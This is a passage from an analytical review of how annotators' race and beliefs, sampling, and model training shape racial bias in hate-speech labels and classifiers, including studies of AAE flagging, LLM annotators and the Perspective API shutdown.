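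The correlation between ratings and racist beliefs is partly circular. One of the anti-Black posts complained about not getting government benefits just for being white, and anyone who thinks minorities have gained more than they deserve will probably find that complaint reasonable. The questionnaire and the rating of that post then measure nearly the same opinion. This objection applies less to the belief that hate speech is harmful, which also predicted ratings much better than race did.

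Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they rated the AAE posts (d = 0.14). The researchers had expected white workers to find these posts more offensive. However, the five posts contained no swearing, and the researchers had kept only posts that three research assistants classified unanimously. This probably removed the AAE posts that outsiders would be most likely to mistake for abuse. Workers with more racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09).

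The second study was closer to ordinary dataset annotation. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts, including 113 anti-Black posts and 270 in AAE, many of them with swearwords or slurs. Annotators' race was not significantly associated with offensiveness or racism ratings for any type of post. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, while conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Conservatives were also more likely to see racism in AAE posts that contained the respelled n-word.

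Only about 35 of these 173 annotators were Black, so the study is weak evidence that race makes no difference. It does suggest that an annotation pool with unusual beliefs could flag too few anti-Black posts and too many posts in AAE.

### Whether beliefs explain the racial gap

In the first study, Black workers scored lower than white workers on racist beliefs (r = −0.19, or a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations). If beliefs affect ratings equally in both groups, this difference alone would produce a correlation between race and offensiveness ratings of

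0.19 × 0.51 ≈ 0.10

That is the entire observed correlation, so on these figures Black and white workers with the same beliefs would have found the anti-Black posts about equally offensive.

Differences in politics can't explain the gap in the same way, because race and politics were uncorrelated in this pool. *A Tale of Two Tweets*, a study of how people respond to offensive tweets from someone's past, also found a racial difference after adjusting for politics. On its measure of consequences for the tweet's author, where higher scores are harsher, Black participants averaged 4.64 for anti-Black tweets and white participants averaged 3.62. For anti-white tweets, the averages were 3.24 and 3.36.

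Politics can matter more than race for some posts. In *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, political orientation was the strongest demographic predictor of whether people called a tweet racist or offensive. People on the left objected more to tweets with #AllLivesMatter, and people on the right objected more to tweets with #BlackLivesMatter.

Even if beliefs explain the whole racial gap in labels, race may still be one of the causes, because being Black in the United States can affect a person's beliefs about racism. *The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013) compared white students at a midwestern university with Black students at two historically Black universities. The white students perceived less racism and were worse at telling historical facts from fiction, and the difference in knowledge statistically accounted for at least some of the difference in perception.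 The two groups also attended different universities, so race may not explain all of the differences between them. But if Black people tend to know more about past racism and therefore notice more of it now, a shortage of Black annotators would change the labels by leaving out some of that knowledge.

### Predicting individuals from groups

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring one person's views from a group's average. In the earlier invented example, 70 percent of Black annotators and 40 percent of others would call the post hateful. If 13 percent of the pool is Black, the best guess for an annotator of unknown race is "not hateful", which is right 56 percent of the time. If the annotator's race is known, the best guess is "hateful" for Black annotators and "not hateful" for everyone else. This is right only 61 percent of the time, even though the groups differ by 30 percentage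 points.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their individual toxicity ratings. Their model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators from Kumar's dataset. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or all annotators aged 25 to 34. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators among the groups.

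Adding annotators' real groups did not significantly improve on the original model or on the model with random groups. For women, the average scores were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. But the study covered gender, age, education and sexual orientation, not race. The model had also already learned from each annotator's own ratings, which leaves little for a group to add. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be a useful starting point when nothing else is known about a person.

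In *Beyond Demographics*, a follow-up that included race, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators. The ratings covered offensiveness, chatbot safety, sentiment, politeness and intimacy, but not hate speech. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education), an identification number, or both.

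For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics slightly improved predictions of their ratings, and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely improved predictions.

This appears to be because the model used demographics to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Latina in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Predictions improved most for annotators with unique combinations of traits and did not consistently improve for those who shared a profile with many others. If the model had learned how, say, older Black men tend to rate texts, predictions for common profiles should have improved too.

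Some of the datasets may have been too small for the model to learn such patterns. The offensiveness ratings came from POPQUORN, where about 32 of the 262 annotators were Black. With data from so few people, a model can hardly separate the rating patterns they share from their individual habits.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that the 2023 study found no effect because it looked at one attribute at a time and had too few ratings per annotator for separate output layers. They combined all available attributes, including race, to predict individual ratings in the Berkeley corpus and Kumar's dataset. On hate speech, their model reached an F1 score of 0.725 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), compared with 0.415 for a text-only model.

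Most of that improvement depended on how the models converted text into numbers. With either of two other standard methods, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech, and adding demographics raised that by only about 0.01. On toxicity, demographics still added 0.03 to 0.04. Nearly all the hate-speech annotators and about two thirds of the toxicity annotators in the test data were also in the training data, so these gains could come partly from the name-tag effect.

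Zhang and Çöltekin also examined which attributes were shared by annotators their hate-speech model treated as similar. Annotators' closest neighbours had the same race 1.21 times as often as expected by chance and the same political ideology 2.57 times as often. This comparison puts race at a disadvantage because most annotators are white. By chance, 69 percent of neighbours would share a race, so the ratio for race could never exceed 1.46. A correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa gives 0.45 for race and 0.30 for ideology. However, these figures provide little evidence about annotators' judgements, since the model calculates similarity from the attributes themselves and would group people by them to some extent even without training.

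### Variation within racial categories

Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, argues that comparing racial averages creates an illusion of groups with shared views on racism. In the paper's first study, as described by Dolan (2025) in *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, 306 Black, Latino and white participants rated anti-immigrant tweets from 1 (not at all racist) to 9 (extremely racist). White participants gave lower ratings on average, but participants disagreed as much within their own racial category as across the whole sample.

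Everyone rated the same tweets three times, and Martinez excluded people whose ratings were unreliable, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Some people rated all the tweets higher, but a significant part of the disagreement was about which tweets were more racist. Political ideology and beliefs about the causes of racial inequality explained some of the disagreement.

This result is less damaging to racial comparisons than it first seems. For two groups that vary equally, with p the share of people in one of them,

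total variance = variance within groups + p(1 − p) × (gap between averages)²

If the groups are equal in size and their averages are half a standard deviation apart, 94 percent of the variance is within groups. With a gap of a full standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions, 80 percent still is. Disagreement within groups will therefore nearly match disagreement overall unless the groups are extremely far apart. This makes race a poor guide to an individual's view, but the difference between the averages can still be real.

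The tweets were about a border wall and a ban on travel from Muslim-majority countries. Black participants might agree more with one another about attacks on Black people, although the wide overlap Sachdeva and colleagues found in the Berkeley corpus gives little reason to expect consensus.

### Attributing polarisation to groups

Ratings are polarised when they form separate clusters, such as several people choosing 1 and several choosing 5. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured how much of this polarisation is associated with particular groups of annotators. Their basic score divides the height of a second peak in the ratings by the height of the main one. If six people choose 1 and four choose 5, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If everyone chooses 1, it is zero.

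For each group, they compared polarisation among its members with polarisation in random sets of annotators:

(polarisation within the group − polarisation within random sets) / (1 − polarisation within random sets)

They applied this to Kumar's toxicity ratings, the ratings from the second study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, and two versions of the DICES chatbot data, from which they used only judgements about racial and other bias. They conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation.

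The results for Black annotators vary across datasets. The value for African Americans was 0.21 in Kumar's data, but this is based on only 356 ratings. It was 0.09 in one version of DICES and −0.04 in the other. Race was not significant in the *Annotators with Attitudes* data.

The meaning of a positive value is also unclear. The formula gives a positive value when a group's members are more divided among themselves than random annotators are. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead interpret it as a sign that the group disagrees with everyone else. On the first reading, Black annotators in Kumar's data are unusually divided, and on the second they have a distinct shared view. The second reading implies that adding Black annotators would move a majority label in a predictable direction, while the first implies that it would not.

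The significance test is also too lenient. It compares a group's value with the average for the random sets, and drawing more sets makes the estimate of that average more precise. With enough sets, even a trivial difference becomes significant. A better test would count how many random sets produce a value as extreme as the group's. The researchers tried this, but it took too much computing power.

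Some comments in the two datasets with small panels remained polarised no matter how the researchers grouped the annotators. This did not happen in DICES, which has about 70 or more ratings per conversation. The researchers suggest that small panels may leave out the people whose views would explain the split, and estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis.

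### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that the people it insults use among themselves, for example to show friendship or pride. Outsiders may not recognise a friendly use, so posts containing reclaimed slurs might be the clearest case for asking Black annotators. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black annotators to judge 100 posts containing forms of the n-word. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

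| Question about each post | Agreement among Black annotators |
|---|---|
| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.19 |
| Whom is it directed at? | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is this, if any? | 0.05 |
| Should moderation software report it if the author is Black? | 0.17 |
| Should moderation software report it if the author is not Black? | −0.06 |

The annotators may have often agreed about posts by non-Black authors despite the alpha of −0.06, because alpha, like kappa, can be close to zero when most annotators want to report nearly every post. The other low figures are harder to explain this way, especially the one for type of reclaimed use, which annotators said they found difficult to judge.

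Interviews suggested that personal history and familiarity with particular references contributed to these differences. In the part of the study on a slur against women, one annotator thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community doesn't by itself make someone a reliable source of correct labels. Their evidence is suggestive but narrow. They recruited annotators through professional networks such as Black in AI, and don't claim that these annotators represent Black people generally. Every post they chose contained a slur, which makes disagreement likely. They also had no non-Black annotators for comparison. Non-Black annotators might have agreed with one another more often, but misread the posts.

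### How a weak predictor can change labels

Race can be a poor predictor of individual ratings and still affect aggregated labels, because a panel combines several votes. Suppose offensiveness ratings follow a bell curve, Black annotators' average rating is 0.30 standard deviations higher than white annotators', and half of white annotators would call a post offensive. About 62 percent of Black annotators would then call it offensive. By majority vote, a panel of five white annotators would label the post offensive 50 percent of the time, and a panel of five Black annotators 71 percent of the time. Yet race would account for only 2 percent of the variation in individual ratings if the groups were equal in size.

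This example probably overstates the effect for a single post. The 0.30 figure comes from each worker's average over five anti-Black posts, and single ratings vary more than averages. The effect would also be much smaller in a realistic pool. If 13 percent of annotators were Black and the rest were white, panels of five would label the post offensive 53 percent of the time.

In the sentiment data, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that Black annotators agreed less with the majority on average. Orlikowski and colleagues found in the same data that demographics barely helped to predict new annotators' ratings. Both findings can be true because the first is about a difference between group averages and the second is about individuals.

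### A pool balanced by race but not by belief

In this invented example, ratings depend on beliefs, and race matters only because beliefs differ by race. Suppose 20 percent of people with strongly racist beliefs and 70 percent of people without them would call a post hateful, whatever their race. If 10 percent of Black people and 40 percent of everyone else hold such beliefs, then 65 percent of Black people and 50 percent of everyone else would call the post hateful.

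| Annotation pool | Black share | Share with strongly racist beliefs | Panels of five that label the post hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the census, typical beliefs | 13% | 36% | 54% |
| Balanced by race, typical beliefs | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| Balanced by race, racist beliefs overrepresented | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Balanced by race, no strongly racist beliefs | 50% | 0% | 84% |
| No Black annotators, no strongly racist beliefs | 0% | 0% | 84% |

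Balancing the pool by race raises the share of "hateful" labels by ten points if the annotators recruited have beliefs typical of their group. If they don't, that share can be anywhere from 41 to 84 percent with the same racial balance. A pool with no Black annotators can produce the same labels as a balanced one. If race also affected ratings independently of beliefs, the last two rows would differ.

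According to *Annotators with Attitudes*, Mechanical Turk workers tend to be liberal, and the makers of some hate-speech datasets have deliberately chosen liberal workers. White annotators in such a pool probably object to anti-Black posts more than most white Americans, so the gap between them and Black annotators may be smaller than in the general population. In the second study, the researchers balanced each panel's white annotators by politics but not its Black annotators, and this choice partly determined which racial differences they could find.

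Asking about beliefs need not take long, since that study used one question per attitude. With such answers and more Black annotators, researchers could compare how Black and white annotators with similar beliefs label the same posts. Any difference would show how much race matters apart from the beliefs measured.

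## What classifiers learn from the labels

A hate-speech classifier can fail Black users by missing posts that attack them or by flagging harmless posts that they write. Lowering the threshold for flagging a post reduces the first error but increases the second. Most research on race and classifiers examines the second error and uses African American English as a rough indicator of the author's race.

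### Two studies from 2019

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless.

The researchers then trained classifiers on two sets of tweets, Davidson's 2017 dataset and a 2018 dataset by Founta and colleagues, which has about 100,000 tweets and five annotators per tweet. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to test tweets that did not have that label in the dataset.

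| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in the labels "offensive" and "abusive". For hate speech, the gap is small in one dataset and reversed in the other. These rates are also calculated by taking the datasets' labels as correct, so if a panel wrongly labeled a friendly AAE tweet offensive, a classifier that did the same would count as right.

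Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The one trained on Davidson's data gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by survey participants who reported their race, the averages were 20.0 percent for African Americans and 13.5 percent for white people. The gap is probably smaller in the second comparison because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. Neither collection had toxicity labels, so the researchers had to assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

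Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including the two above. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods ("white-aligned"). In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave negative labels significantly more often to black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled 17.3 percent of black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of white-aligned tweets.

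This time there was also a clear gap for hate speech, 4.9 percent against 1.9 percent. The reversed result in the table probably reflects the test tweets. Every tweet in Davidson's dataset, including the white-aligned ones, contains a term from a list of suspected hate speech. Most ordinary tweets contain no such term, so a classifier is less likely to label them hateful.

### Keywords and sampling

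Some of these gaps come from a few words. The respelled n-word appeared in 2.25 percent of black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on Davidson's data labeled 57.8 percent of the black-aligned and 64.5 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, so the gap reversed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the word contributes to the overall gap. Black-aligned tweets that contain the word and that the classifier calls hate speech make up

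0.0225 × 0.578 ≈ 1.3 percent

of all black-aligned tweets. The same calculation gives 0.1 percent for white-aligned tweets. This one word therefore accounts for about 1.2 of the 3.0 percentage points between the groups. For the "offensive" label, the same word and a common insult for women together account for about 2 of the 10.8 points.

The rest of the gap must come from other tweets, which may contain other swearwords or harmless features of AAE. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which features the classifiers relied on, but they found that a gap can remain among tweets with the same keyword. Among tweets containing the insult for women, the classifier trained on Founta's data labeled 7.4 percent of black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7 percent of white-aligned ones.

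The way researchers collected the tweets made the problem worse. Some of Davidson's 2017 search terms are common in AAE and turned up far more often on Twitter than the others, so the dataset has too many AAE tweets. Nearly all of them are labelled offensive. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on this data was right about 94.3 percent of the AAE test tweets, which leaves 5.7 percent for errors of every kind. Since it wrongly called 46.3 percent of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, those tweets can have made up at most

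5.7 / 46.3 ≈ 12 percent

of the AAE test tweets. The other 88 percent or more were labelled offensive.

A classifier trained on data with few examples of ordinary African American English (AAE) loses little accuracy by labelling almost all AAE as offensive. Adding Black annotators would fix this only if they labelled many of the same tweets differently. Adding ordinary AAE conversations to the dataset would address the problem more directly.

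### Missing context and the choice of annotators

To test whether context changes the labels, Sap and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely racial background. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

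| Question | Tweet only | Dialect given | Likely race given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them.

Workers in the experiment were 75 percent white, so better context changed the labels even in a mostly white pool. The drop from 42.5 to 30.1 percent is also larger than a modest change in recruitment could produce. Raising the Black share of a pool from 7 to 13 percent replaces six annotators in every hundred, so it can't move the average by more than six points, even if Black annotators accept every tweet and everyone else objects to them all.

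The experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and some of the tweets may have been abusive. Comparing the ratings with the judgements of AAE speakers would have helped settle this.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) interprets the result to mean that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. That is reasonable, but annotation depends on what annotators see and what instructions they receive, as well as on who they are.

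Other evidence also gives little reason to attribute the flagging of AAE to the annotators' race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white workers rated AAE posts about equally offensive. Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated one of the five datasets in the 2019 comparison, yet the classifier trained on it labeled 2.3 percent of black-aligned tweets sexist, compared with 1.2 percent of white-aligned ones. Of the workers who labeled Founta's dataset, 48 percent were in Venezuela. There were probably few African Americans among them, but also few white Americans, and many of the workers may have been unfamiliar with AAE for reasons unrelated to race.

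### Missed attacks on Black people

Sampling can also cause a classifier to miss anti-Black hatred. Two of the datasets in the 2019 comparison have a "racism" label, but most tweets with that label are anti-Muslim. The usual spelling of the n-word appears in only four tweets across both datasets, and the respelled form in ten. A classifier can't learn much about anti-Black racism from so few examples, regardless of who labels them.

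*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They missed hatred expressed indirectly, without slurs or group names, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that oppose hatred, and content related to Black people. Reliance on individual words would explain both kinds of error, but the audit didn't trace the errors to the people who labelled the training data.

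In a small study, *Annotators with Attitudes* compared Perspective's October 2021 scores for 571 posts with ratings by the 173 annotators in the paper's second study. The researchers split the annotators into those above and below the average score for racist beliefs. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of the group above the average and 0.17 with those of the group below it. The p-value for the difference was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

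Both correlations are weak. Perspective's scores account for about 8 percent of the variation in ratings by annotators with more racist beliefs, and 3 percent for annotators with few. The second group may also have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist. Their ratings would then vary little, which could lower the correlation even if Perspective was no closer to the first group's views.

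The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with more racist beliefs do. The correlations can't establish this, because they measure only how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If Perspective had scored every post 0.2 lower, the correlations would be the same.

The study also tested ten characteristics of annotators on four kinds of post and two kinds of rating, for a total of 80 combinations. Twenty had p-values below 0.1, compared with about eight expected by chance alone. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but the result for racist beliefs is too close to the threshold to be strong evidence on its own. The researchers call this part a pilot study.

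The study found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how closely Perspective's scores matched their ratings of anti-Black posts. On AAE posts, the scores correlated slightly more strongly with white annotators' racism ratings than with Black annotators' (a difference of 0.08, p = 0.07). The difference between women and men was larger, at 0.22.

Goyal and colleagues also give Perspective's scores for six comments on which their African American and control pools strongly disagreed. Perspective gave a score of 0.38 to the remark about the killer's race, which all five African American annotators called toxic. Its score was closer to the control pool's judgement for four comments, closer to the African American pool's for one, and halfway between them for the other. The researchers picked these comments as illustrations, so the six scores don't show how often Perspective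 is closer to either pool in general.

### Training on Black annotators' labels

The most direct way to test whether classifiers inherit annotators' judgements is to train the same model on different groups' labels for the same posts. Goyal and colleagues did this with three copies of BERT, one for each of their annotator pools. They used soft labels, the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, so the experiment tests the effect of who annotates but not the effect of majority vote.

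The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers drew their training data from Civil Comments, a collection of news comments. HateCheck is a set of short posts designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

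| Test set | Control pool's model | African American pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

On HateCheck, the African American pool's model would rank about 71 of 100 random pairs correctly, compared with 75 for the control pool's model. On Civil Comments, the African American pool's model did slightly better than the control pool's, with 91 compared with 90. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences this small could come from which annotators happened to be in each pool or from randomness in training.

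A model with a lower AUC doesn't necessarily serve Black users worse, because the labels in the test sets didn't come from the specialised pools. If Black annotators judge some comments differently, a model that learned their judgements accurately would lose points wherever the test labels differ from theirs. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a comment, so two models that rank comments identically have the same AUC even if one flags far more of them.

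Scores for individual comments are more informative. The researchers looked for comments mentioning Black people on which the African American and control pools' models disagreed most. A comment listing homicide statistics by race received 0.39 from the African American pool's model and 0.18 from the control pool's. For a sarcastic comment that began by supposing all Black people are the same, the scores were 0.25 and 0.56.

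The differences go in both directions, as they did among the annotators. This suggests the models learned some of the annotators' disagreements. If a platform removed comments scoring above 0.5, the choice of model would matter only for the sarcastic comment, because both models score the one about crime statistics below that threshold.

As with the pools' own ratings, some of these differences could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't measure how many. It also doesn't report a test on AAE. The researchers suggest using their published annotations to examine the tweets from the 2019 study. If AAE speakers labelled a set of everyday AAE posts, researchers could compare how often each model flags the harmless ones.

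Hiring annotators from one group doesn't make a model fairer to every group. On the synthetic comments, the model trained on the African American pool's labels was better than the control pool's model at separating harmless comments containing the word "muslim" from toxic comments without it, but worse at this for "gay" and "queer".

### Labels from language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of human annotators to label text. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Okpala and Cheng, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama-3 labelled seven hate-speech datasets, and the researchers trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers gave negative labels such as "hate" or "offensive" to AAE tweets more often than to tweets in standard American English, and had a higher false-positive rate for AAE.

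No human panel voted on these labels, so a classifier can penalise African American English even without majority voting or a shortage of Black annotators. Human judgements may still have influenced the labels, because language models learn from text that people write and often from people's ratings of their answers. The classifiers could also have learned from how the original researchers selected the posts.

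Telling the language models a tweet's dialect made the problem worse, the opposite of what happened with human workers in 2019. A platform therefore can't assume that adding context will correct a model just because it changed people's ratings.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested whether dialect affects toxicity judgments when the content is the same. Nineteen language models judged 20 short messages, each in a standard version and an African American English (AAE) version. The AAE versions had grammatical features such as "ain't", double negatives and a missing "is". Eighteen of the models called the AAE versions toxic more often than the standard ones. Across all 19 models, the average difference was 9.1 percentage points.

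The paired messages make the same statements, so differences in topic can't explain the gap, as they could in the 2019 comparisons. But the messages all expressed confrontation or frustration, so the result may not apply to friendly conversation. Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying a list of features, and AAE speakers might have phrased them differently. The tests ran from January to March 2026 on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer their makers' newest.

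Dialect had a much larger effect than the author's name. In a separate test with short self-introductions, a typically Black name lowered the share of texts that models judged professional in tone by an average of 0.9 percentage points, while writing in African American English (AAE) lowered it by 77 points. A test that only swaps names could therefore miss most of the bias against AAE.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult even for systems built for moderation. The audit *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) found that models' agreement with human judgements of posts containing them was close to chance and often below it. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score among the general-purpose models, and ShieldGemma the highest among the moderation models. Steering the models' judgements raised F1 for four systems, including a gain of 0.29 for ShieldGemma on posts with the n-word, but lowered it for two others.

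Several of the systems in this audit were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. People also disagree with each other, as the Black annotators Chance and colleagues studied did, and this limits how well any model can score.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, weeks before its planned shutdown. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

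The shutdown will make it impossible to repeat the tests described here on Perspective. Repeating them exactly was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which rescoring one well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The scores that *Annotators with Attitudes* collected in 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to the service in its final year.

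Jigsaw never documented its annotators' demographics. According to Hartmann and colleagues, outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flags African American English but can't tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the texts they labelled. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can use these scores to study Perspective's past behaviour, but not to test it on new sentences.

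Perspective's errors may also persist in other models after the service ends. Google and others have used it to remove text marked as toxic from language models' training data. If the filter removes harmless AAE more often than other harmless text, the resulting models have fewer examples of how AAE speakers ordinarily write. Some classifiers that could replace Perspective may have similar errors because of their training data. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions.

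## Whose judgement a label should record

A label can be biased only in relation to a standard, meaning some account of what the label ought to say. If Black annotators disagree with a label, that counts as bias only if the label should match their opinion. Researchers and platforms use at least three standards:

- the average opinion of a population, such as all US adults or all users of a platform
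- the judgement of the target group, the people a post attacks, demeans or stereotypes
- the correct application of a written policy, whatever anyone thinks of the post

The right label for the invented post from earlier depends on whose judgement the label should record. Seventy percent of Black people and 40 percent of others would call the post hateful, which comes to 44 percent of a population that is 13 percent Black. The right yes-or-no label is therefore "not hateful" by the population's opinion and "hateful" by Black people's opinion. The table shows how often a majority vote by a panel of five would give the right label.

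| Panel of five | Right by the population's opinion | Right by Black people's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No Black member | 68% | 32% |
| Drawn from a pool that is 13% Black | 61% | 39% |
| All Black | 16% | 84% |

If a label should record the whole population's opinion, a panel with no Black members is right more often than one drawn from a pool that matches the census. Non-Black annotators lean more clearly towards "not hateful" than the whole population does, so small panels of them choose that label more often. Even panels from the pool that matches the census are wrong most of the time if the label should record Black people's opinion. There is no column for the written policy because the number of people who find a post hateful doesn't determine whether it breaks a rule.

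With soft labels, a panel with no Black member has an average error of about 4 percentage points relative to the population's opinion (the missing Black share times the gap between the groups, 0.13 × 0.30), and the full 30 points relative to Black people's opinion. Chance alone typically shifts a five-person average by about 22 points, so for someone who wants the population's opinion on a single post, the size of the panel matters more than its racial mix.

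Fleisig and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing two senses of "bias". Statistical bias is the difference between an estimate's expected value and the true value, and societal bias is prejudice. If researchers treat the average label as the truth, an annotator who dissents because she knows more about a post counts as statistically biased, even though the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

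### Collecting opinions and applying a rule

The first two standards need annotators' opinions, while a written policy requires annotators to set their opinions aside. Röttger and colleagues call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In their experiment on annotation guidelines, they told the descriptive group to ignore what other people might find hateful and the prescriptive group to ignore their own feelings.

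Disagreement between annotators may reflect a real difference in values if they are giving opinions, but if they are applying a rule, it means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Majority vote is a sensible way to correct slips in applying a rule, but it discards much of what a survey of opinions is meant to collect.

Röttger and colleagues judge that Davidson's 2017 dataset does not clearly belong to either approach, because its definition of hate speech included subjective criteria such as the poster's apparent intent. In their experiment, annotators given only a short definition disagreed among themselves about much the same posts as annotators following their feelings did. That makes it hard to say what Davidson's labels would have to match to be unbiased.

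The high agreement under detailed guidelines shows that annotators applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule was good. The experiment also can't show whether guidelines remove racial differences, because the researchers recruited annotators in the UK and didn't record their race. Röttger and colleagues warn that a written rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it. When annotators follow a written policy, representation depends less on who the annotators are and more on who writes the policy.

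Labels collected for one purpose don't always suit another. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some Mechanical Turk workers whether images and forum comments broke an invented rule, and asked others only whether the features that the rule prohibited were present. Twenty people judged each item in each condition. Workers were more likely to find a prohibited feature than a violation, although any one of the features was enough to break the rule.

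For forum comments, the average gap was less than 8 percentage points. Only 3.5 percent of individual comments showed a significant difference, which is no more than chance could produce. Annotators were slightly reluctant overall to find a violation, with little sign that judgements of particular comments were reversed. Even so, models trained on the feature labels found more violations than people did. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that annotators consider the penalty that might follow from finding a violation.

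*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each post. Other people could then check the label against that guideline, which they can't do when the post is only marked "hateful".

### The argument for the target group

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are typically well suited to judge whether a statement harms that group. They are the people most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. Written out in full, the argument runs:

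1. Members of the target group bear the harm.
2. They more often recognise coded attacks and the group's own usage.
3. A label should track harm.
4. Therefore, their judgement should have priority.

Black people clearly bear most of the harm of an anti-Black post. But some posts set two groups against each other, for example by claiming that members of one hurt members of the other, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach handles these less well. Moderation can also do harm, as when a platform removes a Black user's friendly message. A defender of the approach can reply that everyone harmed deserves to be heard and that a dataset can store each group's judgement separately. This works for a dataset, but a platform that must either keep or remove the post still has to decide how much weight to give each group's judgement, and the argument offers no way to do that.

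People who bear a harm also have a stake in how it is judged, which is why courts keep victims off juries. The reply is that no annotator is neutral, since people who are never the target of racist jokes may have a stake in being free to tell them.

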